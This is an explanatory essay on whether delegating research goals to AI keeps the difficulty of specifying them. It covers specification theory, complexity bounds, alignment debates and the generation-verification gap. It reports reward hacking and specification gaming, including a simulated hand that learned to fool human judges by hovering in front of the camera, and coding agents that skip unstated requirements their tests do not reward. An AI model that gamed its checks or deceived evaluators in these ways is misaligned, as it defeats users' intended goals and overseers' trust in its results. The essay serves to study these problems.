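# Does delegating a research goal to an AI inherit the difficulty of specifying the goal?

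## What is handed over when a research goal is delegated

Delegating a research goal means asking someone else to find something one does not yet have, such as a proof, a drug, a program, or a better battery. People have long delegated such goals to one another, and economists study what goes wrong as the principal–agent problem, in which the party doing the work understands the task differently from the party who assigned it, or has different reasons for doing it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where designers have to convey to a system exactly what they want it to do.

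Asking an AI for "a good design" spares a person the work of designing, but she still has to convey what "good" means and recognise a good design when she sees one. People disagree about how much of the original work remains in those two tasks.

A researcher can delegate a goal in three ways. She can describe the solution and leave the other party only to build it. She can supply a test that any solution must pass and let them find one. Or she can state her wish in ordinary language and let them work out what would satisfy it.

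### A cooler for a hot bedroom

Suppose a woman whose bedroom is too hot to sleep in asks an AI system to find a good room cooler. If she hands over drawings that specify the compressor, the fan and a hose through the window, the AI has nothing left to find, and if she could make the drawings, she had little reason to ask. She might instead hand over a test that requires a thermometer on the bedside table to show 24 °C or less half an hour after someone switches on the prototype, and the parts to cost under $200. Or she might only type "find me a good room cooler."

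Her *intended goal* is what she wants, including requirements she has not stated or noticed. She wants to sleep through a hot night. She would also object to a machine that is loud, drips on the floorboards or heats her son's bedroom next door, but she thought of none of this when she wrote the test. The *specification* is whatever she hands over to convey the goal, which may be a sentence, a formal statement, a set of tests or a score. The *checker*, or verifier, is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects a candidate. The thermometer reading is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

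Suppose the system returns an air conditioner with no exhaust hose. It blows cold air from the front onto the bedside table and releases heat from the back into the same room, along with the heat of the motor. The thermometer shows 22 °C and the parts cost $150, but the room as a whole gets warmer. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the specification in a way that defeats the intended goal. It can happen without malice, because a search for cheap designs that pass the test will tend to find this one.

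An evaporative cooler, which blows air over wet pads, fails differently. It cools the air by the bed as well as by the door, but it also makes the air damp, and in a closed bedroom the sleeper ends up clammy. The measurement was sound, but the specification didn't limit humidity, and she may not have known it needed to until she lay there.

She can fix both problems by adding a second thermometer by the door and a humidity gauge, though each fix requires some knowledge of how coolers fail. If the searching system neither sees nor optimises against the second thermometer, it serves as a *held-out test*. The share of bad designs that she still accepts is her *false acceptance rate*.

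Real cases look much like the invented one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), titled after its term for reward hacking, describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. A fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but few people would think to write down those conditions. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about sixty examples by then. They add that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it, which suggests replacing the checker with a person. But people can be fooled too. In one experiment, a simulated hand trained on human judgements to grasp an object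 learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that matches the designer's desires completely. The *design specification* is what the designer builds into the system, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does. Their example is a robot that should move a mug in reasonable time without breaking it or anything else. The formula they imagine for it rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position but, as they word it, does not penalise breaking the mug.

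### Meno's question and Simon's reply

Doubt that anyone can search for what she does not yet know goes back to Plato. In the *Meno*, which Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints in English, Socrates and Meno fail to define virtue. Meno then asks how Socrates will look for a thing he does not know, what he will put forward as the subject of the search, and how he will recognise the thing if he finds it. A person delegating research faces the last two questions, since she has to write a specification and then check what comes back.

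Socrates answers that the soul already knows everything from earlier lives and only needs reminding, and he demonstrates this on a slave boy. He shows the boy a square with sides of two feet and asks for the side of a square with twice the area, which would be eight square feet. The boy guesses four feet and then three, but counts areas of sixteen and nine. Socrates then draws the diagonal, and the boy counts again and finds that the square built on it has an area of eight.

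Whatever this exchange proves about the soul, it is a clear example of delegation. The boy could not produce the answer, but he could count up an area, so he was able to reject two wrong answers and accept the right one when Socrates drew it. Nobody in the dialogue has such a test for virtue, which is what Meno had asked about.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, revived the Meno paradox in 1966, which holds that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you do not, you cannot expect to find it. Polanyi's answer was that scientists have tacit knowledge, a foreknowledge of the solution that they cannot put into words but that lets them recognize good problems and judge where to look. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox can be resolved without tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the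 founders of AI, agreed. Simon (1977), in *Discussion*, a reprint of a 1976 note, rejects Polanyi's premise that knowing what you are looking for leaves no problem to solve.

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell gave the reply its plainest form in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). To state a problem, they said, is to designate a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. To solve it is to generate a candidate that passes. Their example is the equation

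AX + B = CX + D.

Anyone who can substitute a number for X in AX + B = CX + D and compare the two sides can recognise the solution without knowing it beforehand. A crude way to generate candidate solutions is to try one number after another. A better method compares the equation with the form of the answer, "X = some number", and removes the differences by subtracting CX and B from both sides, then dividing by A − C. This gives X = (D − B)/(A − C) without any wrong guesses or prior knowledge of the answer.

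The example makes the reply look a little stronger than it is, because the form of the answer reveals most of how to find it. Newell and Simon pointed out that knowing how to test a thing is different from knowing how to construct it. Any chess player could recognise checkmate, but nobody had a procedure for generating winning strategies. A generator with B options at each step faces B^D paths after D steps, so it needs information about which to try. If solutions are scattered at random, no searcher can do better than chance. A test defines success and when to stop, but guidance on where to search has to come from a pattern among the candidates that the searcher can detect. When a goal is delegated, the AI takes on the work of finding that guidance.

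In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon later extended the account to scientific discovery, which he treated as ordinary problem solving. Engineers have since built the arrangement at scale. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI discovery, describes an emerging standard loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and the model is trained on those that pass. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from AlphaGo, where the rules of Go determine the winner, to AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs and uses a proof-checking program to verify each one. It also cites a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The counterexample was discovered with the help of an AI model, was made public in July 2026, and can be verified with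 a brief calculation.

In the dispute between Simon and Polanyi, Chuma and colleagues agree with Simon that a test and a generator are enough to find solutions that nobody had. But Simon also held that the information guiding the search could in principle be stated, and the strongest systems that search this way are guided by valuations learned inside neural networks, which nobody has managed to write down as rules. This supports Polanyi, but it matters less to a person who only receives the result than another question Chuma and colleagues raise, which is who decides which problems get a test at all.

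*Flood and Harvest* (2026), a paper on machine-generated mathematics, gives a different answer to Meno. It relies on the theory of learning in the limit, where a learner sees more and more examples from an unknown collection. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that generating members of such a collection is a different problem from identifying it. A generator can reach a point after which everything it produces belongs to the collection, without ever being able to confirm that it has the right one. This is of limited help to the woman with the hot bedroom, who wants to know about the one cooler in front of her, because there is no guarantee of when the generator will reach that point. The method also needs a supply of genuine examples to start from.

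### When the test itself is missing

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution, together with a mechanical way to apply it. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets that condition if one has a proof checker. Chess meets it only in principle, because "best move" has an exact meaning but nobody can compute it. A chess program instead maximises an approximate score for positions, which is a proxy in the sense used above, and the move with the highest score can be far from a winning one.

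An architect who sets out to design a house has no definite criterion for judging the design. The client mentions the size of the family, the number of rooms and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. The other requirements emerge during the work. The architect remembers only on reaching the heating system that the house should stay at 70 °F, that the coldest night to expect is −5 °F, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. The heating system is then a well structured problem, but the house as a whole is not. Because the architect solves the parts one at a time, they may not notice when a later decision breaks a requirement that an earlier one had met, and some requirements never come to mind. Simon also quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments helped settle the final arrangements,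 so no single person there could have written the specification.

The architect gets most of the requirements from memory and reference books, which is why a request with little detail can succeed. Anyone who knows coolers will think of noise, damp and exhaust hoses when asked for "a good room cooler", and an AI system trained on the handbooks can supply these too. However, it cannot look up facts about the particular household, such as that the son sleeps next door.

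Simon was optimistic about ill structured problems. He saw no sharp boundary between them and well structured problems, and no reason to think that solving them takes new kinds of mechanism. He said, with only slight exaggeration, that well structured problems are ill structured ones that somebody has formalised. But he conceded that much of the effort goes into formalising a problem and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. For delegation, this concession matters at least as much as his optimism, because it leaves open who does the formalising.

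In the same year, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a harder kind of problem in public policy, which they called *wicked problems*. The parties to a wicked problem do not agree on what the problem is, and attempts to solve it change it. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, groups wicked problems with ill-defined and ill-structured ones and holds that structuring them, like solving them, calls for systematic procedures. Simon's architect starts without a test and gradually acquires one, whereas a planner with a wicked problem may never have a test that everyone accepts. Even the cooler becomes a slightly wicked problem if it vents into a courtyard shared by six flats, because measuring the temperature will no longer settle what counts as good.

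### The question and three answers

When a person delegates a research goal, she gives a system a specification of the goal she has in mind. The system searches for solutions, and a checker accepts one candidate. The delegation succeeds if that candidate meets her intended goal, and the checker's acceptance is her evidence that it does. The question is how hard it is to get a specification and a checker good enough to make that evidence sound, compared with finding a good solution herself. "Hard" here covers the hours, computing time and knowledge that each task would require.

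One answer is that delegation removes the difficulty, because the person delegating only has to recognise success. She can tell when she has slept well without understanding compressors. Simon's reply to Meno suggests this answer, as does a well-known argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

On the opposite view, delegating the design of a cooler leaves the full difficulty of specifying the goal in place. To tell a good cooler from one that only looks good, the person who delegates must know what makes coolers good, including the failures that a thermometer would not detect, and someone who knew all that could have designed the cooler herself.

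Delegating a research goal may bring back only part of the difficulty of specifying it. How much comes back depends on the task's *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how hard it is to produce a good solution and how hard it is to recognise one. The gap may be enormous for a mathematical proof in a formal language and small for a national housing policy.

The answer matters for plans to hand AI systems alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If recognising is enough, the people in charge need only know a sound alignment method when they see one. If recognising takes the same knowledge as inventing, they must already have what they hoped the AI would provide. Mistakes also surface later. A sleeper learns about a bad cooler on the first hot night, while the users of a bad alignment method may learn about it only after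 they have come to depend on the system they built with it.

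## When a goal can be stated more briefly than its solution

Factoring a large number is much easier to request and check than to do. Suppose someone needs the two prime numbers whose product is a certain 20-digit number. She can state the request in one line and check any answer with one multiplication. An AI that tried one divisor after another might need billions of divisions to find the answer, and every two digits added to the number would multiply the work by about ten. Better methods need fewer steps, but still far more work than the check. The P versus NP question in complexity theory is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

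Someone who asks an AI to factor a 20-digit number saves nearly all the work and has nothing left to explain, because the number already determines its factors. A request for a good room cooler leaves out some of what separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Search and information

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string recording a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

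Now let V be a test in the form of a program that reads any string of 0s and 1s, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects it. Let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that does this job, and suppose V accepts at least one string. The following program finds a solution:

1. List all strings, shortest first, and in alphabetical order within each length.
2. Run V on each string in turn.
3. Print the first string that V accepts, and stop.

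This is Newell and Simon's test and generator with the crudest generator possible. The program consists of V and a few lines of looping, and those lines stay the same whatever V is. If x* is the string it prints and c is the length of the loop, then

K(x*) ≤ K(V) + c.

The first solution that passes a test contains at most a constant amount more information than the test, though it can be much longer. A one-page test might lead to a thousand pages of drawings, but a short program could reproduce them all from that page.

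The bound does not limit how long the search takes. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of up to n bits, so finding a solution 1,000 bits long could take more than 10^301 runs of the test. A good searcher spares the person this work, but it cannot use V to infer a preference that V does not contain.

Unlike a program that tries every string in order, a real AI may return a design containing much information that the test lacks. This information comes from the AI's training, from what it looks up, or from random choices, which are unrelated to what the person wants. Delegation therefore saves the person the search, but the information that distinguishes good designs from bad ones must still come from the test or from what the AI has learned or can find out.

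Physical tests have one advantage over programs. When the AI builds a cooler and reads the thermometer, it can learn facts about heat and air that neither it nor the woman who wants to sleep had to know beforehand. But it can't learn from the thermometer whether she minds damp air.

### Counting what is missing

It is possible to put a number on what a specification leaves out. A yes-or-no fact that rules out half of the remaining candidates carries one bit of information. If a share q of the candidates that pass the test is good, the specification lacks

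log₂(1/q) bits.

If half the accepted designs are good, the stated goal is missing one bit of information, and if one in a thousand is good, it is missing about ten bits. This share of accepted designs that are good, q, differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad candidates that pass. The value of q also depends on which passing designs the AI tends to return, and a harder search can lower it.

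Suppose a good cooler must meet 20 independent yes-or-no requirements, and the woman with the hot bedroom states 12 of them. Every accepted design meets those 12. How many of the other eight it meets depends on how often the AI's designs satisfy requirements she didn't state.

| How often each unstated requirement holds | Share of accepted designs that are good | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 8.0 |
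| 80% | 17% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1 |

At 50%, the AI is in effect guessing each unwritten requirement at random, and she would have to look through about 256 designs to find a good one. At 95%, with the same 12 written requirements, two designs out of three are good, because the AI's background knowledge has supplied 7.4 of the eight missing bits.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that resembles this example. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated ten and omitted ten. In 41.1% of cases, the language models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The proportion was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances,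 such as a warning about the weather. An average can hide this unevenness. If the AI always meets seven of the eight unstated requirements but meets the eighth only 60% of the time, the average is still 95%, yet four designs in ten are bad because they miss the eighth.

Background knowledge also changes without notice. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2024, it was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it.

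In a harder test, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models simple requests on a simulated iPhone. One user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone has to send the full sound to both earbuds, which the user doesn't mention but the model could discover by looking at the settings. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met 72.7% of the criteria on average and met all of them in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. If each scenario had four criteria and the model met each one independently 72.7% of the time, it would have passed only 28% of the scenarios. The failures evidently cluster in certain scenarios, so the assumption of independence in the cooler example is probably too pessimistic. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so 48.3% is not a typical success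 rate for everyday requests.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected three junior researchers' conversations with an agent that searches the literature and writes reports with citations. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher had rephrased a question, the final version contained something the original lacked. The researchers had left out the scope of the question, such as a period or a place, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and their preferences about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions, so that a question about "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became one about "pain relievers", and graded the answers against the full question.

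The answers served the original question less well, but the documents they cited supported their claims about as often as before. The agents also searched more widely, using fewer of the user's words and more terms that came from neither the user nor the documents. They were still competent at finding and citing evidence, but they had less information about what the evidence was for. This is the difference between search and information in a working system, although a language model did the grading.

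### The case that no short wish is safe

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a searcher that knows nothing about people. The searcher is the Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until an outcome its owner has specified occurs. The owner's mother is inside a burning building, and the owner, in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The device does not take English, so the owner identifies her from a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The owner could add a condition against explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck.

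Each patch closes only one of many routes. The owner cares about her life, her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog, and nobody can tell in advance which of these the chosen route will affect. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgements, so their Kolmogorov complexity is finite, but he expects it to be large.

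In the calculation above, the Outcome Pump has a tiny q because most ways of moving a body quickly away from a burning building kill the person. A firefighter given the same short wish would not blow anything up, because firefighters don't consider plans that involve explosions. So how much the owner has to write down depends on the searcher as well as on human values. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a genie is safe only if it shares all the wisher's criteria, which makes the wish superfluous. His argument is strongest for a searcher whose habits are nothing like a person's.

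In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about a worry of this kind. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes share a constraint, such as a budget, so once it binds, more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot raises that score as far as possible.

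If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute she left out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly, use what that freed to raise an attribute she mentioned, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This need not be catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a company that recommends content and values four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Setting each amount to 5 gives a total value of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.1 and set the other two to zero, if they cannot go lower. The total would then be about 14.1 instead of 20.

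The main theorem shows that the person's utility ends up at or below any given level, however low, if even one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every number u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimising.

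These assumptions do not fit every request. Any cooler that brings the bedside down to 24 °C passes the thermometer test, so there is no benefit in making the cooler louder to get the room colder than that. Some omitted attributes, such as the colour of the case, barely conflict with the stated ones, and others cannot get very bad on a budget of $200. The theorem is more worrying for open-ended goals like "as much revenue as possible", where the system always has a reason to sacrifice a little more of whatever the score leaves out.

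Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In one, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it. If the score weighs the mentioned attributes as the person does, any increase in the score then makes her better off. She doesn't have to say how much each unmentioned attribute matters, but the robot must somehow avoid changing many things that nobody has listed for it.

Alternatively, she can regularly revise the score to cover whatever she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often she intervenes. Without the assumption about waste, her best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately. At least in the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. She supplies the missing information gradually and never writes a complete specification.

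### Limited tasks and unwritten terms

Many requests are far simpler than human morality. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* considers one that carries out short-term goals for its users, such as painting all the cars on Earth pink. According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a goal counts as a task if putting in more and more effort does not keep improving the result. The system can stop once the cars are pink, can consult the user along the way, and needs only enough power for the job. Choosing a useful task and a safe way to do it might therefore be simpler than specifying everything people value.

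The instruction "just paint the cars pink" is hard to specify because of the word "just". The system should not paint everything in sight in case some of it is a car, or use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper. It also should not use poisonous paint or run over people in its way. Arbital describes a hope that general rules can cover much of this. A system needs to know a great deal about human values to avoid *bad* side effects, but "avoid *big* side effects" may take far fewer words to specify. Even that rule has loopholes, since a system could keep its impact low by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

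A commenter on the Arbital page objects to solving these problems one at a time. The commenter argues that a request to paint cars pink is evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and that an AI should learn to predict that approval. The user would reject poisonous paint, so an AI that has learned to predict her approval will avoid it without a rule against it. As the commenter says, how much an AI can learn this way is an empirical question.

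People already rely on unwritten terms when they hire one another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions to an AI with commercial contracts, which economists regard as almost always incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot verify some of what the parties care about. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

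Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase of water is in her path. She walks around it even though the contract does not mention vases. A robot scored only on boxes carried will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the law and social norms around the contract, which imply a term against breaking things. Both parties know those norms when they sign, so neither has to write them down.

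The right action depends on the circumstances, so the norms can't be reduced to a short rule such as "never break a vase". Perhaps nobody will care about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and time is running out, though they may care a great deal if it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that an AI will need some way to consult the norms around it, as the worker does.

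According to the literature on contracts, adding measurable terms can also make results worse by drawing effort away from whatever is left unspecified. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can give better results. Similarly, a precise requirement for the cooler's temperature could draw effort away from comfort.

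### Understanding a request and acting on it

Unlike the robot, the worker with the boxes knows that people dislike broken vases and has reasons to act on that knowledge, including her wages, reputation and conscience. Language models have acquired much of this knowledge since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote, but it is disputed whether they have anything equivalent to her reasons for acting on it.

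Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had suggested. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what its users intended rather than what they literally typed, and it gave sensible answers to questions about which outcomes are good. Barnett infers that developers will soon be able to use such a model's answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He does not claim that the model cares about the outcomes it judges.

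One commenter reduced the proposal to a line of code that asks GPT what is good. The line is short because the model already contains the complicated part. Human values may have high Kolmogorov complexity on their own but low complexity given everything the model knows, just as a library call number is short even when the book is long. According to an older Arbital article that Barnett quotes, a function that works out human values from evidence could be much simpler than the values written out in full, but no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism by 2017.

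Another commenter replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, since a stranger on the phone lacks context and answers slowly, while a language model inside the system can share all of the system's information. Both sides have a point. An instruction to consult a model is only as useful as the model's judgment, and the instruction's brevity doesn't show how good that judgment is.

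Yudkowsky denies that he expected machines to find human values hard to understand. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, he says the essay is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to *want*, not what it could predict. In his reply to Barnett, he argues that getting something into an AI's preferences is a different and harder problem than getting it into its predictions. He says developers have no reliable way to shape preferences, and that more complicated values create more chances to get them wrong.

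Some of Barnett's readers asked how anyone could distinguish a model that prefers an outcome from one that only predicts what people prefer. One reader accepted that today's models care about human preferences but doubted this would remain true of much more powerful systems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more optimistic, arguing that models already follow instructions in situations far from their training. It cites research on models trained on narrow sets of instructions, but much of its author's confidence comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Such evidence is useful for someone who wants a cooler from a present-day AI, but much less conclusive about the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

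An AI can also fail to act on what it understands for a mundane reason. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, points out that an AI agent may recognise an unstated requirement but skip it because the tests that determine its reward give no credit for it. The software around the agent often also includes an instruction to make as few changes as possible. So a woman who wants to estimate q for her cooler needs to know how often the coolers the AI designs are quiet. Asking it whether sleepers dislike noise does not help, because it will say they do even if its designs are loud.

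### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

People who delegate work seem to act on a distinction like this. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The briefs for the colleague gave a goal, the reasons for it and room to explore, while those for the AI gave detailed steps, selected background material and instructions on when to stop and ask. One participant reused the whole human brief for the AI and added a list of rules, including one requiring a daily report and another that said "Never make assumptions".

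The participants expected a person to work out the requirements they had not written down. One said of a human expert, "I hired them because they know where to go." They expected an AI to follow a brief literally and, in another participant's word, "steamroll" ahead when something was unclear. One participant would not give a colleague 5,000 files, because reading them would take too much of the colleague's attention, but saw no such problem with an AI.

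These briefs show only what people believed about AI, because Petridis and colleagues did not have either version carried out. Those beliefs may be out of date, and the longer brief may not work better. Yang and colleagues found that models followed each requirement less reliably as a prompt stated more of them, with performance falling by up to 19%. Each added line gives the AI information but also makes it slightly more likely to neglect the other lines. Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only the requirements a model tended to miss, which means testing what that model does by default.

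The participants said they wanted an AI that questions a request before starting on it. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants on mobile phones, separates details that an assistant can infer from a user's past activity, such as a regular habit, from those it must ask about because only the user can supply them, such as what is different about today. For the cooler, an order history might show that she buys quiet appliances, but not where her son sleeps.

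Questions do not help with a preference that a user has not formed yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation between users and agents, includes preferences that users recognise only after the agent shows them something relevant. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models on recommending items from a catalogue. All of them did well when they received the user's full preferences at the start, but none reached that level through conversation with users who were still working out what they wanted. Access to the user's past ratings barely helped, but full descriptions of the items under discussion helped a lot.

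## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

People who cannot describe what they want can often recognise it when they see it. How much work they save by delegating then depends on how hard the result is to check. Complexity theorists have studied the difficulty of checking most precisely, for problems whose answers are definitely right or wrong.

In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If she is given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. Finding such a list is far harder, because even a network of only 1,000 people contains more than 10^263 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

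### Problems with an easy check built in

To complexity theorists, an algorithm is fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a fast algorithm can check. The question "does this network contain k people who are all friends?" is in NP, because a list of the k names is a proof that a fast algorithm can check.

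Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the proof. Nobody has proved that NP contains any other problems. If it does, which is what P ≠ NP means, then some problems are easy to check and hard to solve. But NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would imply nothing about problems that lack an easy check.

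Even for problems in NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to be easy to check. If an AI reports that a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, there is no list of names to check, and no known kind of short proof would always work. Similarly, a woman told that no cooler on the market meets her conditions has no single cooler she can inspect to confirm it.

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP and failed. The second is that a fast algorithm for any one of those problems would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Gasarch finds the second more compelling but says neither is a proof.

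A proof either way might also matter less in practice than it sounds. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Or P could differ from NP while existing programs still handle the cases people care about.

### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

P ≠ NP would not settle how much harder finding a solution is than checking one, but a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would set a minimum for one problem. That problem, 3-SAT, asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables, or their opposites, and requires at least one of the three to hold. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the list, while trying every assignment can take 2^n passes. Under the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, there is a constant c > 0 such that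 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in October 2026. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input.

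The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still n at 65,536 variables. It falls to three quarters of n at 2^64 variables and to half of n at 2^256, a 78-digit number. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the actual algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it saves no time on any formula that a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

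The presumed gap for 3-SAT has therefore shrunk in theory but not in practice. For some other problems in NP, it hasn't shrunk even in theory. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities, because restating the problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables for the 3-SAT result to help. Theorists had also used the hypothesis to argue that trying all groups of k people is essentially the fastest way to find k mutual friends. That argument no longer holds, though its conclusion may still be true.

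Whether P equals NP remains open. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. Anthropic and OpenAI then each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November, and Aaronson raised his confidence to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A smaller gap of this sort doesn't hurt someone who delegates, because searching takes less work while checking takes the same amount as before. The worst case is also a poor guide to how long an AI will need for one particular problem. Fortnow notes that P = NP would in theory allow people to find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. AI models now find many such proofs, although no one has shown that P = NP.

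### A request that is easier to meet than to check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that people who expect checking to be easier are thinking of problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is a request for a computer program that halts, or eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts.

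Writing a program can be easier than checking one because the writer can stick to simple programs, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes the same pattern in formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Producing a grammatical string is easy if any string will do, but it can become as hard as the hardest problems in NP if the string must also meet other requirements. A program that recognises grammatical strings never has the easy version of its task, because it cannot choose its input.

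Wentworth's critics replied that a person who delegates only has to judge the program she receives, not every possible program, and can send it back if she can't follow it. Suppose the AI returns a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. Whether it halts depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, so she rejects it and asks for something simpler. She could decide in advance to accept only programs whose loops run a fixed number of times. This rule would reject many programs that halt, but every program it accepted would halt.

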